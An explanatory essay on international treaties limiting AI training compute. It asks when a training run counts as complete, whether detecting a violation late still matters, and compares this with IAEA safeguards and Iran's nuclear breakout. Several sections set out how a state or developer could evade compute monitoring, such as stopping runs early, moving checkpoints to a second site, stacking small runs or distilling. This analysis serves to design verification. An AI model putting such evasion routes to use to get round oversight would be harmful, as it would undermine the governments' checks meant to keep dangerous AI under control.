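# From a completed AI training run to usable dangerous capability: how long it takes and what late detection is worth

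## How an AI model is made, and the claim that late detection is worthless

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Many models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have trillions. Developers start with weights that are close to random and run an automatic procedure, called training, that keeps changing them until the function does something useful, such as answering a question or writing a working computer program. The result is a file, and anyone who has that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

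Some researchers want governments to limit the largest training runs by international agreement. They fear that a capable enough model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack the networks a country depends on, or that people could lose control of it. Several writers think that detecting a violation after the run has ended would be too late, much as it would be too late to learn that a state had already built a nuclear weapon. Judging that view requires some knowledge of what developers do before and after a run ends.

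### The stages of making a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, divides development into stages that begin with collecting data and continue past release. In practice the stages overlap, and different developers sometimes handle different ones. Developers first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and poor-quality pages, and sometimes cut passages that contain dangerous knowledge.

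Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage, needing a great deal of computing power and data. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in long passages. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then works out which small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more likely, and makes that change. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips share the work, holding copies of the weights between them and constantly exchanging their adjustments.

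Chips fail often enough in a run of this size that developers save the weights at regular intervals. If something breaks, they restart from the latest saved copy, called a checkpoint, instead of from the beginning. A checkpoint is weaker than the final model, but it can be run or trained further, so a run that stops halfway still produces a model.

A freshly pretrained model is good at little besides continuing text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grading program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Through post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use tools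 such as a web browser. Developers also train it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international report.

Developers then evaluate the model, though they usually test earlier checkpoints too. They give it exam questions, programming tasks or simulated break-ins to see what it can do and what it refuses to do. A test with clumsy instructions will understate a model's ability, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Much of this work is building scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory or other copies of itself to cooperate with. Scaffolding doesn't change the model's weights, but it can allow a model that could otherwise only describe a task to carry it out.

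The last stage is deployment. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and the weights stay fixed while it runs. Governments could also set rules at this stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of states checking that powerful models go into wide use only after someone has evaluated the risks and judged them manageable.

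Specialists measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) per second in the number format developers commonly use. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

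### What an agreement would forbid, and what detection means

Agreements target computing power, or "compute", largely because it is the ingredient that outsiders can see. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives three reasons: the most advanced models cannot do without compute, large amounts of it need buildings and power that monitors can observe, and governments can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Nobody can also predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, so a limit on capabilities would be hard to apply in advance, and agreements limit FLOP instead.

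The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for halting the development of AI more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. The draft counts any process that changes the weights as training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not prompting. By the estimates they cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit for a training run. States would also monitor every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, since a cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach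 10²⁴ FLOP. Detecting a violation means obtaining evidence, good enough for the other parties to act on, that somebody trained a model above the limit or without the required approval. The evidence might be prohibited work on monitored chips or an undeclared cluster. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also propose looking for newly made chips that disappear between the factory and a monitored site. They expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first of these methods to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

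These methods differ in when they can detect a forbidden run. Inspectors on site, cameras and measurements of power or network traffic can reveal one while it is still going. Other checks cover work already done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes bookkeeping in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier reruns a sample of the declared work, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A gap in that register or a whistleblower's report could easily come to light only after the run is over. Under the draft treaty's article on training, a state that discovers a run above the limit must report it, and must halt it if it is still under way.

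### The claim

The most direct statement of the difficulty is *Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, which the national-security magazine War on the Rocks published in August. Daley proposes a milder bargain than a ban. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it, and both would go on developing AI. The aim is to give each side warning. If the regime finds a prohibited run only after a developer has trained the model and copied it, Daley argues, it supplies "information, not a warning", and it may have caught the violator "only after the most consequential step has occurred". He treats this as a design requirement, not a reason to give up. He wants chips or data centres to certify what they are doing continuously during training, a quick procedure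 for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps.

Researchers who want an outright ban hold a stronger version of this claim. Scher and colleagues write that the world must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. One of them, Barnett, has since developed the point at length in *The Closing Window* (2026), which lists the development of a "catastrophically dangerous" model among the events that are almost impossible to reverse. This category includes models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that somebody could modify into either.

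None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. **The steps left after a run is complete are short.** Post-training, testing and scaffolding take little time beside the run itself and the preparations for it. A developer whom inspectors catch at the end of the run has almost finished.
2. **These steps need little computing power and leave little to detect.** Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use), according to Barnett, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the result. The monitoring that works on a huge data centre would then have little to look at.
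3. **Anyone who holds the weights can copy them at almost no cost.** The weights of the largest openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.
4. **Nobody can verify that every copy is gone.** A government could delete a model in good faith and still have no means of proving it to a rival.
5. **Usable capability turns into serious harm or lasting advantage before others can respond.** "Usable" here means that the holder can call on the capability reliably for a real purpose, outside a test.

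If all five hold, detection after completion is nearly worthless.

The premises rule out different responses by a government that learns of a finished run. It might try to take the model away, which fails if copies cost nothing and nobody can prove deletion. It might try to interrupt the remaining work by cutting off chips or raiding a laboratory, which fails if the work is quick and needs only a small cluster. It might also accept that the model exists and prepare for its use by repairing vulnerable software, stockpiling vaccines or restarting its own AI programme, which fails if the harm, or the rival's lead, comes before the preparations are ready. The conclusion therefore needs the fifth premise even when the other four are true, because a state can hold a model that nobody can take back and still need a long time to do anything decisive with it.

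Those who make the claim understand that fifth premise differently. Barnett worries especially about models that can automate AI research, since these could drive fast progress through inference alone, with no further large training run to detect. Daley raises the possibility, without asserting it, that a big enough lead brings a lasting first-mover advantage, and he points out that a leader who believed this would have little reason to accept any monitoring. He also says that his comparison with nuclear arms control is about method, not strategy, because some nuclear agreements depend on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, and a race that might end in a monopoly lacks that basis.

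The word "nearly" also leaves room for some value, since late detection would at least tell governments whom to punish and whom to watch. Barnett thinks the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model should trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance for leaks, though he doubts this would be enough, since copies might have left before the surveillance began. Daley's sentence is also narrower than the conclusion above, because it describes a model that a developer has trained "and then copied". For Barnett that condition adds little, because ordinary training already spreads copies of the weights over many chips and leaves many checkpoints. The definition of a complete run is also open to dispute, but roughly, a run is complete when whatever training the agreement limits has ended.

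Others think that governments can still control a finished model, or at least respond to a violation they discover late. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that with serious effort states could verify rules on AI development and on the use of AI in data centres within a few years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models rivals who can still restart their own programmes when they find a secret advance within the response window, the time in which a response still helps. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in compliance checks, a cheater facing near-real-time verification would have to complete the decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

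## Breakout time and weaponization in the nuclear case

In nuclear arms control, officials have put figures on how late detection can come before it is too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, inspects civil nuclear material around the world. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), all but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those states may still hold nuclear material for purposes such as generating power, so they declare how much they have and where. Inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material and watching the sites. The IAEA calls this work safeguards, which here does not mean the safety measures that AI developers build into their models.

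### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or enriched uranium, which is uranium with a raised share of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA bases its inspections on a "significant quantity" of this material, which the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

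The second figure, "conversion time", is how long a state would need to turn a given form of material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. In estimating it, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the workshops already exist, that the state has tested its processes, and that it has made, assembled and tested all the weapon's non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the stolen material to the workshop, put the weapon together and do anything after that.

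In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA defined "detection time" as the longest period that may pass between a diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use) and its discovery. It held that this period should roughly match the conversion time. The reasoning is that a fully prepared state only has to convert the material after taking it, so inspectors who discover the loss before conversion is finished do so before a weapon exists. The IAEA used this to set goals for how soon its inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing.

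| Form of the material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

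The goal equals the upper end of the conversion time in the last two rows, but is three to four times the conversion time in the first row. By the IAEA's figures, a fully prepared state that took metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts well before the next inspection. The system therefore already allows for some late detection of the most dangerous material, partly because a state would still have to assemble the weapon, and partly because most states are probably nowhere near as well prepared as the IAEA assumes.

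An on-time inspection can still miss a loss. In 2001 the IAEA planned its accounting checks to have either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detecting a missing amount, depending on the level of assurance it wanted, and usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent or less. It also allowed longer intervals between inspections in states where it had concluded that no undeclared material or activity existed, and it has since moved towards a separate inspection plan for each state. The IAEA doesn't expect to catch everything and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying.

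### The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, if it decided to, whereas conversion time concerns material it already has. The term "breakout time" became central to the negotiations that led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The journal article *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* even treats breakout time as a creation of those talks.

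When the talks began, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), an American non-profit. The American negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time falls when a state has more enriched uranium, when that uranium is more highly enriched, or when more centrifuges (the machines that do the enriching) are running. Negotiators can therefore allow a larger stockpile in exchange for fewer centrifuges without changing the breakout time. The final text let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges, use 5,060 of them for enrichment over ten years, and hold at most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* estimates that Iran would have needed more than a year under these limits to produce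 enough material for a bomb.

A year was meant to give governments enough time to respond. If inspectors noticed within a month that Iran had begun enriching uranium for a bomb, governments would have had about eleven months left to negotiate, impose sanctions or use force. The calculation was cautious in one respect, because it assumed that Iran would use all its available material and machines at once.

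The one-year estimate applied only to the sites Iran had declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. American officials thought Iran more likely to use secret sites if it ever made weapons material, so the estimate described the less likely route. According to Defense One, using secret sites alone would have taken much longer, but nobody would have been tracking its progress. The estimate also excluded the time needed to build a weapon. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout was a "useful metric" for setting negotiating goals, a more modest role than it came to play in public argument.

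President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By December 2020 breakout time had fallen to three or four months. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that it was "probably less than one week".

If breakout takes one week, a monthly inspection can't give warning. Inspectors were at Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), and the remaining warning came from those frequent visits. Even then, governments could have counted on a few days of warning at most.

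State Department officials also concluded that returning to the deal's limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time. Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges, and its engineers would keep that knowledge even if an agreement required Iran to ship uranium abroad or put machines into storage.

### The further time that weaponization takes

A state that has enough material for a bomb must still weaponize it, which means turning it into a device that explodes and, usually, that a missile or aircraft can carry. Published estimates of how long this would take Iran range from a few months to three years.

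When negotiators concluded the JCPOA, American intelligence agencies thought weaponization would take Iran about a year. They assumed Iran could enrich uranium at the same time, so the total was also about a year. In April 2022 a State Department official repeated the estimate to the Congressional Research Service and said it accounted for gaps in Iran's knowledge and the "fastest reasonable path" to closing them. By then enrichment would have taken only about a week, so by the official American estimate, weaponization made up nearly all the time between a decision to build a bomb and having one.

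General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need only "several months" to produce a nuclear weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. Norman and Gordon (2023), in *Iran Could Produce Nuclear Weapon in Several Months*, reported that other Western officials were still saying a year or more. Two years later Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told PolitiFact that Iran would need several months or more to build a nuclear device and one to two years to build a small, light one. In June 2025 CNN reported that American intelligence put Iran three years away from a weapon, which the US government disputed. Other estimates ran from seven months to a year, according to The Jerusalem Post.

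Much of this spread probably comes from estimating the time to different endpoints. A device that a state could test underground is easier to build than a warhead that survives a missile flight, and Kimball gives one figure for each. The United States Institute of Peace's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* gives "several months or more than a year" for building the warhead and fitting it to a delivery system together.

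The time needed for weaponization also depends on how much of the work a state has already done. American agencies believe that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003. In early 2024 their annual threat assessment stated that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but assessments later that year and in 2025 left that statement out. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran may have resumed work on the missing technologies. If it did, it has already completed part of the year's work.

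The strikes of June 2025 changed the estimates again. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), American intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to go from enrichment to a finished bomb before the strikes, and nine months to a year after them. The article is a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald and based on unnamed officials. The second estimate hadn't changed by May 2026, after two more months of war.

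Weaponization, the last stage, is much harder to watch than enrichment. Enrichment takes large plants, and Iran's declared plants held known quantities of uranium that inspectors could measure. The early assembly work for a weapon needs only "small, non-descript facilities," according to *Steps to Weaponization*, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal. FDD estimates that Iran might bring in the weapons-grade uranium only about two months before finishing. Taking uranium out of a monitored site would alert the IAEA, but much of the other work could be done by then. FDD has an interest in making the threat look urgent, but its point about timing is sound, because safeguards track nuclear material and most preparatory work doesn't need any.

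The IAEA's conversion time treats the non-nuclear work as finished because inspectors can't be sure of seeing it. Disagreement over Iran also suggests that this work is hard to detect. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency had no information in June 2025 of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, while Israel has maintained that such an effort was under way in secret at the time. The IAEA could, however, give a figure for Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram.

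The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* criticises breakout estimates for oversimplifying weaponization and ignoring the political decision to build a bomb. The criticism is fair, but governments preparing a response have little else to plan with, because enrichment is the part of the path to a bomb that outsiders can time with some confidence.

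### What happened when detection came late

Until the 1990s, safeguards concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Baker found that inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite regular inspections. The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its members adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system as of 2023, though only a few states are known to have tested it with a serious violation. He also notes that in every case of missed sites under the older rules, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Detection in those cases was late by the IAEA's standard but still came in time to matter.

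South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and the 1980s, while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then dismantled them. It joined the treaty in 1991 but admitted to the weapons only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament. The IAEA was then looking for something that had already existed for years, which is the situation people fear with AI.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. They compared that with the uranium South Africa had put under safeguards, including the metal from the dismantled weapons, and found the two consistent. They also visited the buildings where the weapons had been made and checked that South Africa had destroyed or converted the remaining equipment.

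The government wanted the inspectors to succeed and gave them access to sites and staff that no unwilling state would have offered. Even with that access, they could check the government's account only because the uranium still existed and they could weigh it.

In North Korea, accounting worked but the response failed. North Korea declared a small amount of separated plutonium in 1992. When IAEA scientists analysed samples from its plants, physical traces of past separation suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

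A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until late 2002, when the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first weapon in October 2006. Other governments had more than thirteen years between the IAEA's request and that test, and the deal paused the programme for about eight of them. North Korea reached a bomb because nobody found a response that it would accept and that others were willing to enforce, not because the old plutonium was discovered late. The subject was still on the agenda of the IAEA's board in September 2026, when the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) thanked the agency for its latest report on safeguards in the country. IAEA inspectors have not worked there since 2009.

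Iran is an example of verification breaking down. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities of 25 kg each, which is why news reports describe it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA halted its checks when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. Its own goal is to verify unirradiated material of this kind about once a month.

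Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for restarting inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, according to the Persian text of the IAEA's latest report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. A second war began in February 2026.

By mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and in the previous three months they had visited only the Bushehr power station. Grossi wrote to the IAEA's board on 13 November that his agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors could not check a further 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium, The Business Times reported. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" that it has never been inside, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about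 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

Other evidence partly fills the gap. In March 2026 Grossi said that just over 200 kg of the 60 percent uranium had been in tunnels at Isfahan and that satellite images showed no sign that anyone had removed it, according to the Croatian news site tportal. The images aren't conclusive, and a month earlier the IAEA had described "regular vehicular activity" at the tunnel entrance, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). In June Grossi cited only a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October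 he said nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair its bombed sites, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

Seventeen months had passed since the last full checks, and American intelligence thought that Iran needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. By that estimate, Iran could have finished one if it had started soon after the strikes and kept the work hidden. No government has published evidence that it did, and American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that enrichment had not resumed. But confidence in those statements rests on satellites and spies, because the June 2025 strikes that delayed the programme also ended the inspections that had been measuring it.

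### Why late detection keeps some of its value

Other governments can still act against Iran's uranium after losing track of it, because the material still exists and can be destroyed or removed. According to the Reuters report on American intelligence, slowing Iran much further may require doing one or the other to the remaining stockpile. American officials have considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan for that purpose. A raid there would be dangerous and might not find everything, but Iran would lose whatever uranium the soldiers carried out.

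The material can also be counted, and an old count remains useful. Inspectors who return to Iran will be able to compare whatever they find with the earlier figure of 440.9 kg. Some uncertainty would remain, since the measurements aren't perfect, some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and the IAEA lists borrowing material from another site during an inspection among the ways a state might hide a theft. A shortfall of one significant quantity would still be worth investigating years later, as it was in North Korea. Under the IAEA's rules, safeguards on nuclear material end when the agency determines that the material is used up, diluted beyond use or practicably irrecoverable.

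Each additional bomb takes time, plants and machines to make. A state that secretly built one would have to repeat the enrichment for a second, so other governments that learned of the first could still act to prevent the next ten. This is a weaker aim than stopping a state from going nuclear, and it would be little comfort to the neighbours, but a stockpile of fifty poses a different threat from a single bomb. The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 mattered partly because it damaged the country's capacity to enrich more uranium, even though much of the existing uranium probably survived.

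The same uranium also cannot be in two places. If Iran moved half its stock to a new site, the old site would have half as much, and if Iran gave an ally enough for a bomb, it would have that much less itself. This is the sharpest difference between uranium and the weights of a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy while keeping the original.

Knowledge is a less reassuring exception to this pattern. Iran kept what it learned from running advanced centrifuges, so even a full return to the 2015 limits would have gained less time than before. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks Israel's killing of several leading Iranian nuclear scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He says "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". South Africa's engineers still knew how to build weapons in 1991, but outsiders trusted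 the dismantling because the engineers no longer had any unaccounted uranium to use.

To build a nuclear missile, a state has to divert the material, accumulate enough of it, shape the parts, assemble a device, and fit it to a missile. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's detection deadline falls roughly when the state would be shaping the parts, and the one-year breakout time was meant to give governments warning before the state had enough material. A finished training run may be closer to a stock of uranium than to a finished bomb, depending on how much work remains after it and, first of all, on what an agreement counts as finished.

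## When a training run counts as complete

A developer could consider a training run complete when pretraining ends, when reinforcement learning ends, when a checkpoint can first do something dangerous, or when its own staff first put the model to work. These dates may be months apart and don't always come in that order, and the choice among them determines when the time for a response starts to count. A government that learns of a secret run a week after pretraining ends is late by the first definition but may be early by the others.

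### Four dates for one model

The end of pretraining is the easiest date to identify, because the developer has usually decided in advance how much text and compute to use, and the largest single job on the cluster stops. Counting from this date makes late detection look more valuable than other completion dates do, because the time left to respond then includes all of post-training. The date also suits older models better than newer ones, because more of a newer model's capability comes from post-training.

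A model is closer to being usable at the end of reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning has no natural end, because a developer can always write more tasks and resume training, even after releasing the model. A violator could therefore keep claiming that its run was unfinished.

Governments mostly fear a model that can do some particular dangerous thing, so the date that matters most to them is when a checkpoint first has that ability. This may be well before the developer plans to stop training. Finding that checkpoint takes testing, and a developer who tests badly will identify it too late or miss it. In a secret run, only the violator could do the testing. For declared runs, Scher and colleagues combine compute limits with testing. If a checkpoint shows worrying abilities, the body that administers their proposed treaty may pause that run, or a whole class of runs, even when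 the developer has stayed within the limits.

A capability can start to have effects when the developer first uses the model internally. A company can have a model write its code or plan its experiments without having any customers, so a model that could automate much of AI research could have effects through internal use alone. Outsiders would struggle to see internal use begin, because the computation looks much like any other inference. It can also begin before training ends, since a developer can use a partly trained checkpoint while the run continues.

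### Runs that don't end cleanly

The choice of date matters most when a run doesn't go from start to finish in one place. The table shows when each date would fall in four awkward cases.

| Case | End of pretraining | End of reinforcement learning | First dangerous checkpoint | First internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer stops a run at 90 percent of its planned compute | May never come | May never come | May already have come | Can come at once |
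| Someone copies a checkpoint out and trains it further at another site | Comes at the second site, if at all | Comes at the second site, if at all | Can come at either site | Can come at either site |
| A small further run pushes a permitted model over the line | Came earlier, lawfully | May come a second time | Comes during the small run | May have come before the model was dangerous |
| A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs | Comes for the new model, perhaps after a modest run | Comes for the new model, if at all | Probably came earlier, in the stronger model | Probably came earlier, in the stronger model |

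A training run that stops at 90 percent of its planned compute is practically complete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, about five weeks of progress would make up for the missing tenth, and less than eight months would make up for the missing half of a run that stopped halfway.

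This is a rough comparison. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and this last stretch tends to improve a model more than its share of the compute suggests. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is therefore probably worse than a smaller model trained to completion with the same compute. If the missing tenth of the run is the reinforcement learning, the developer may be left with a model that only continues text. But whoever holds the checkpoint can do the missing training later.

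A second site can also supply the remaining compute. If the first site did 90 percent of the work, the second needs only a ninth as much compute, and can finish in the same amount of time with a ninth as many chips. Inspectors at the first site would find an abandoned run, and monitors looking for clusters big enough for the whole run could overlook the second site.

When somebody trains a permitted model a little further, what matters most is how far the model was from the line. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, observe that if dangerous abilities appear only at about a hundred times the compute of today's models, a violator saves almost no compute by starting from an existing model. By the same reasoning, a small run may be enough for a model that is already just below the line. If an agreement lets developers train right up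 to a limit, many models will be in that position after a few years.

The last case in the table is distillation. A developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the answers. The new model gains part of the strong model's ability with much less compute. It is usually weaker than the original, so distillation mainly spreads a capability that already exists. But distillation can turn a model too large to run on modest hardware into one that a small group could use, and the new model's compute record will look harmless.

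### How the MIRI draft counts compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids some of these difficulties because a violation occurs when a run passes a set number of operations or starts without the approval it needs, regardless of when the run is completed. Suppose a developer secretly spreads a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, evenly over 100 days, which Seferis and Fist give as a typical length for frontier training. The run passes 10²² FLOP, the level above which runs need approval, after six hours. It passes the absolute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on day 25. If the developer stops at 90 percent, the run will have been over the limit for 65 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same 100 days would pass the approval level in about a quarter of an hour and the absolute limit after a day.

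Scher and colleagues put the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, given current methods. That margin provides some of the warning time, much as the IAEA looks for missing uranium instead of waiting for a bomb. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a tenfold margin will be gone in about two years, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

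Before starting any run above 10²² FLOP, honest developers would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing at the site. A variant of the treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, is looser. Under it, the authority's silence for 30 days counts as approval, though the authority can extend that period. Both versions also help catch cheats, because an inspector who finds an undeclared run above 10²² FLOP has found a violation and doesn't need to work out how large the run was going to be.

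The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is aimed at existing models. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and developers have published the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can try to limit further training. The draft therefore classes any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, even if it is really continued pretraining. Under this limit, someone who resumed training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could add roughly 3 percent to its compute.

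This limit is harder to enforce than the one on new models. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. Two years is a long time to keep a project secret, and few violators would want to wait that long, but ten weeks is manageable. Whether that much extra training could make a permitted model dangerous depends on what post-training can achieve. Scher and colleagues describe a future method that makes much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to their agreement, and say it might arrive with little warning.

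The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. If one site trains a new model to 9 × 10²³ FLOP and another adds the same again, the model has had almost twice the limit even though neither site has exceeded it. The draft defines training broadly enough that a sympathetic reader could treat the two sites' work as a single process, but a state defending itself would probably say there were two. The second site would be in violation if its work counted as post-training, but that depends on when pretraining ended, which is the sort of question a compute limit was supposed to avoid. Both runs would have needed approval, so an alert authority would probably see the connection. The gap matters more when inspectors find the second site years later and have to show which rule it broke.

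The compute a strong model uses to produce answers for distillation is left out of the count for another reason. The model's weights don't change during this work, so it isn't training under the draft, and only the new model's own run counts towards a limit. The authority could still detect or restrict distillation in runs above 10²² FLOP, because it can inspect their training data, which would contain the answers, and because they may use only techniques from an approved list, which could exclude distillation. Neither check applies below 10²² FLOP.

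European law comes closer to counting everything that has gone into a model. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run and counts the developer's later work as part of the same model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting that it will, so the duty can begin during training.

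The European rule sets a much higher threshold for outsiders who modify a model. They take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or about 33 times MIRI's limit on post-training. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A threshold this high makes sense in a law that decides who must test and document a model, but in a ban it would permit almost any small further run.

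### Splitting a run into pieces

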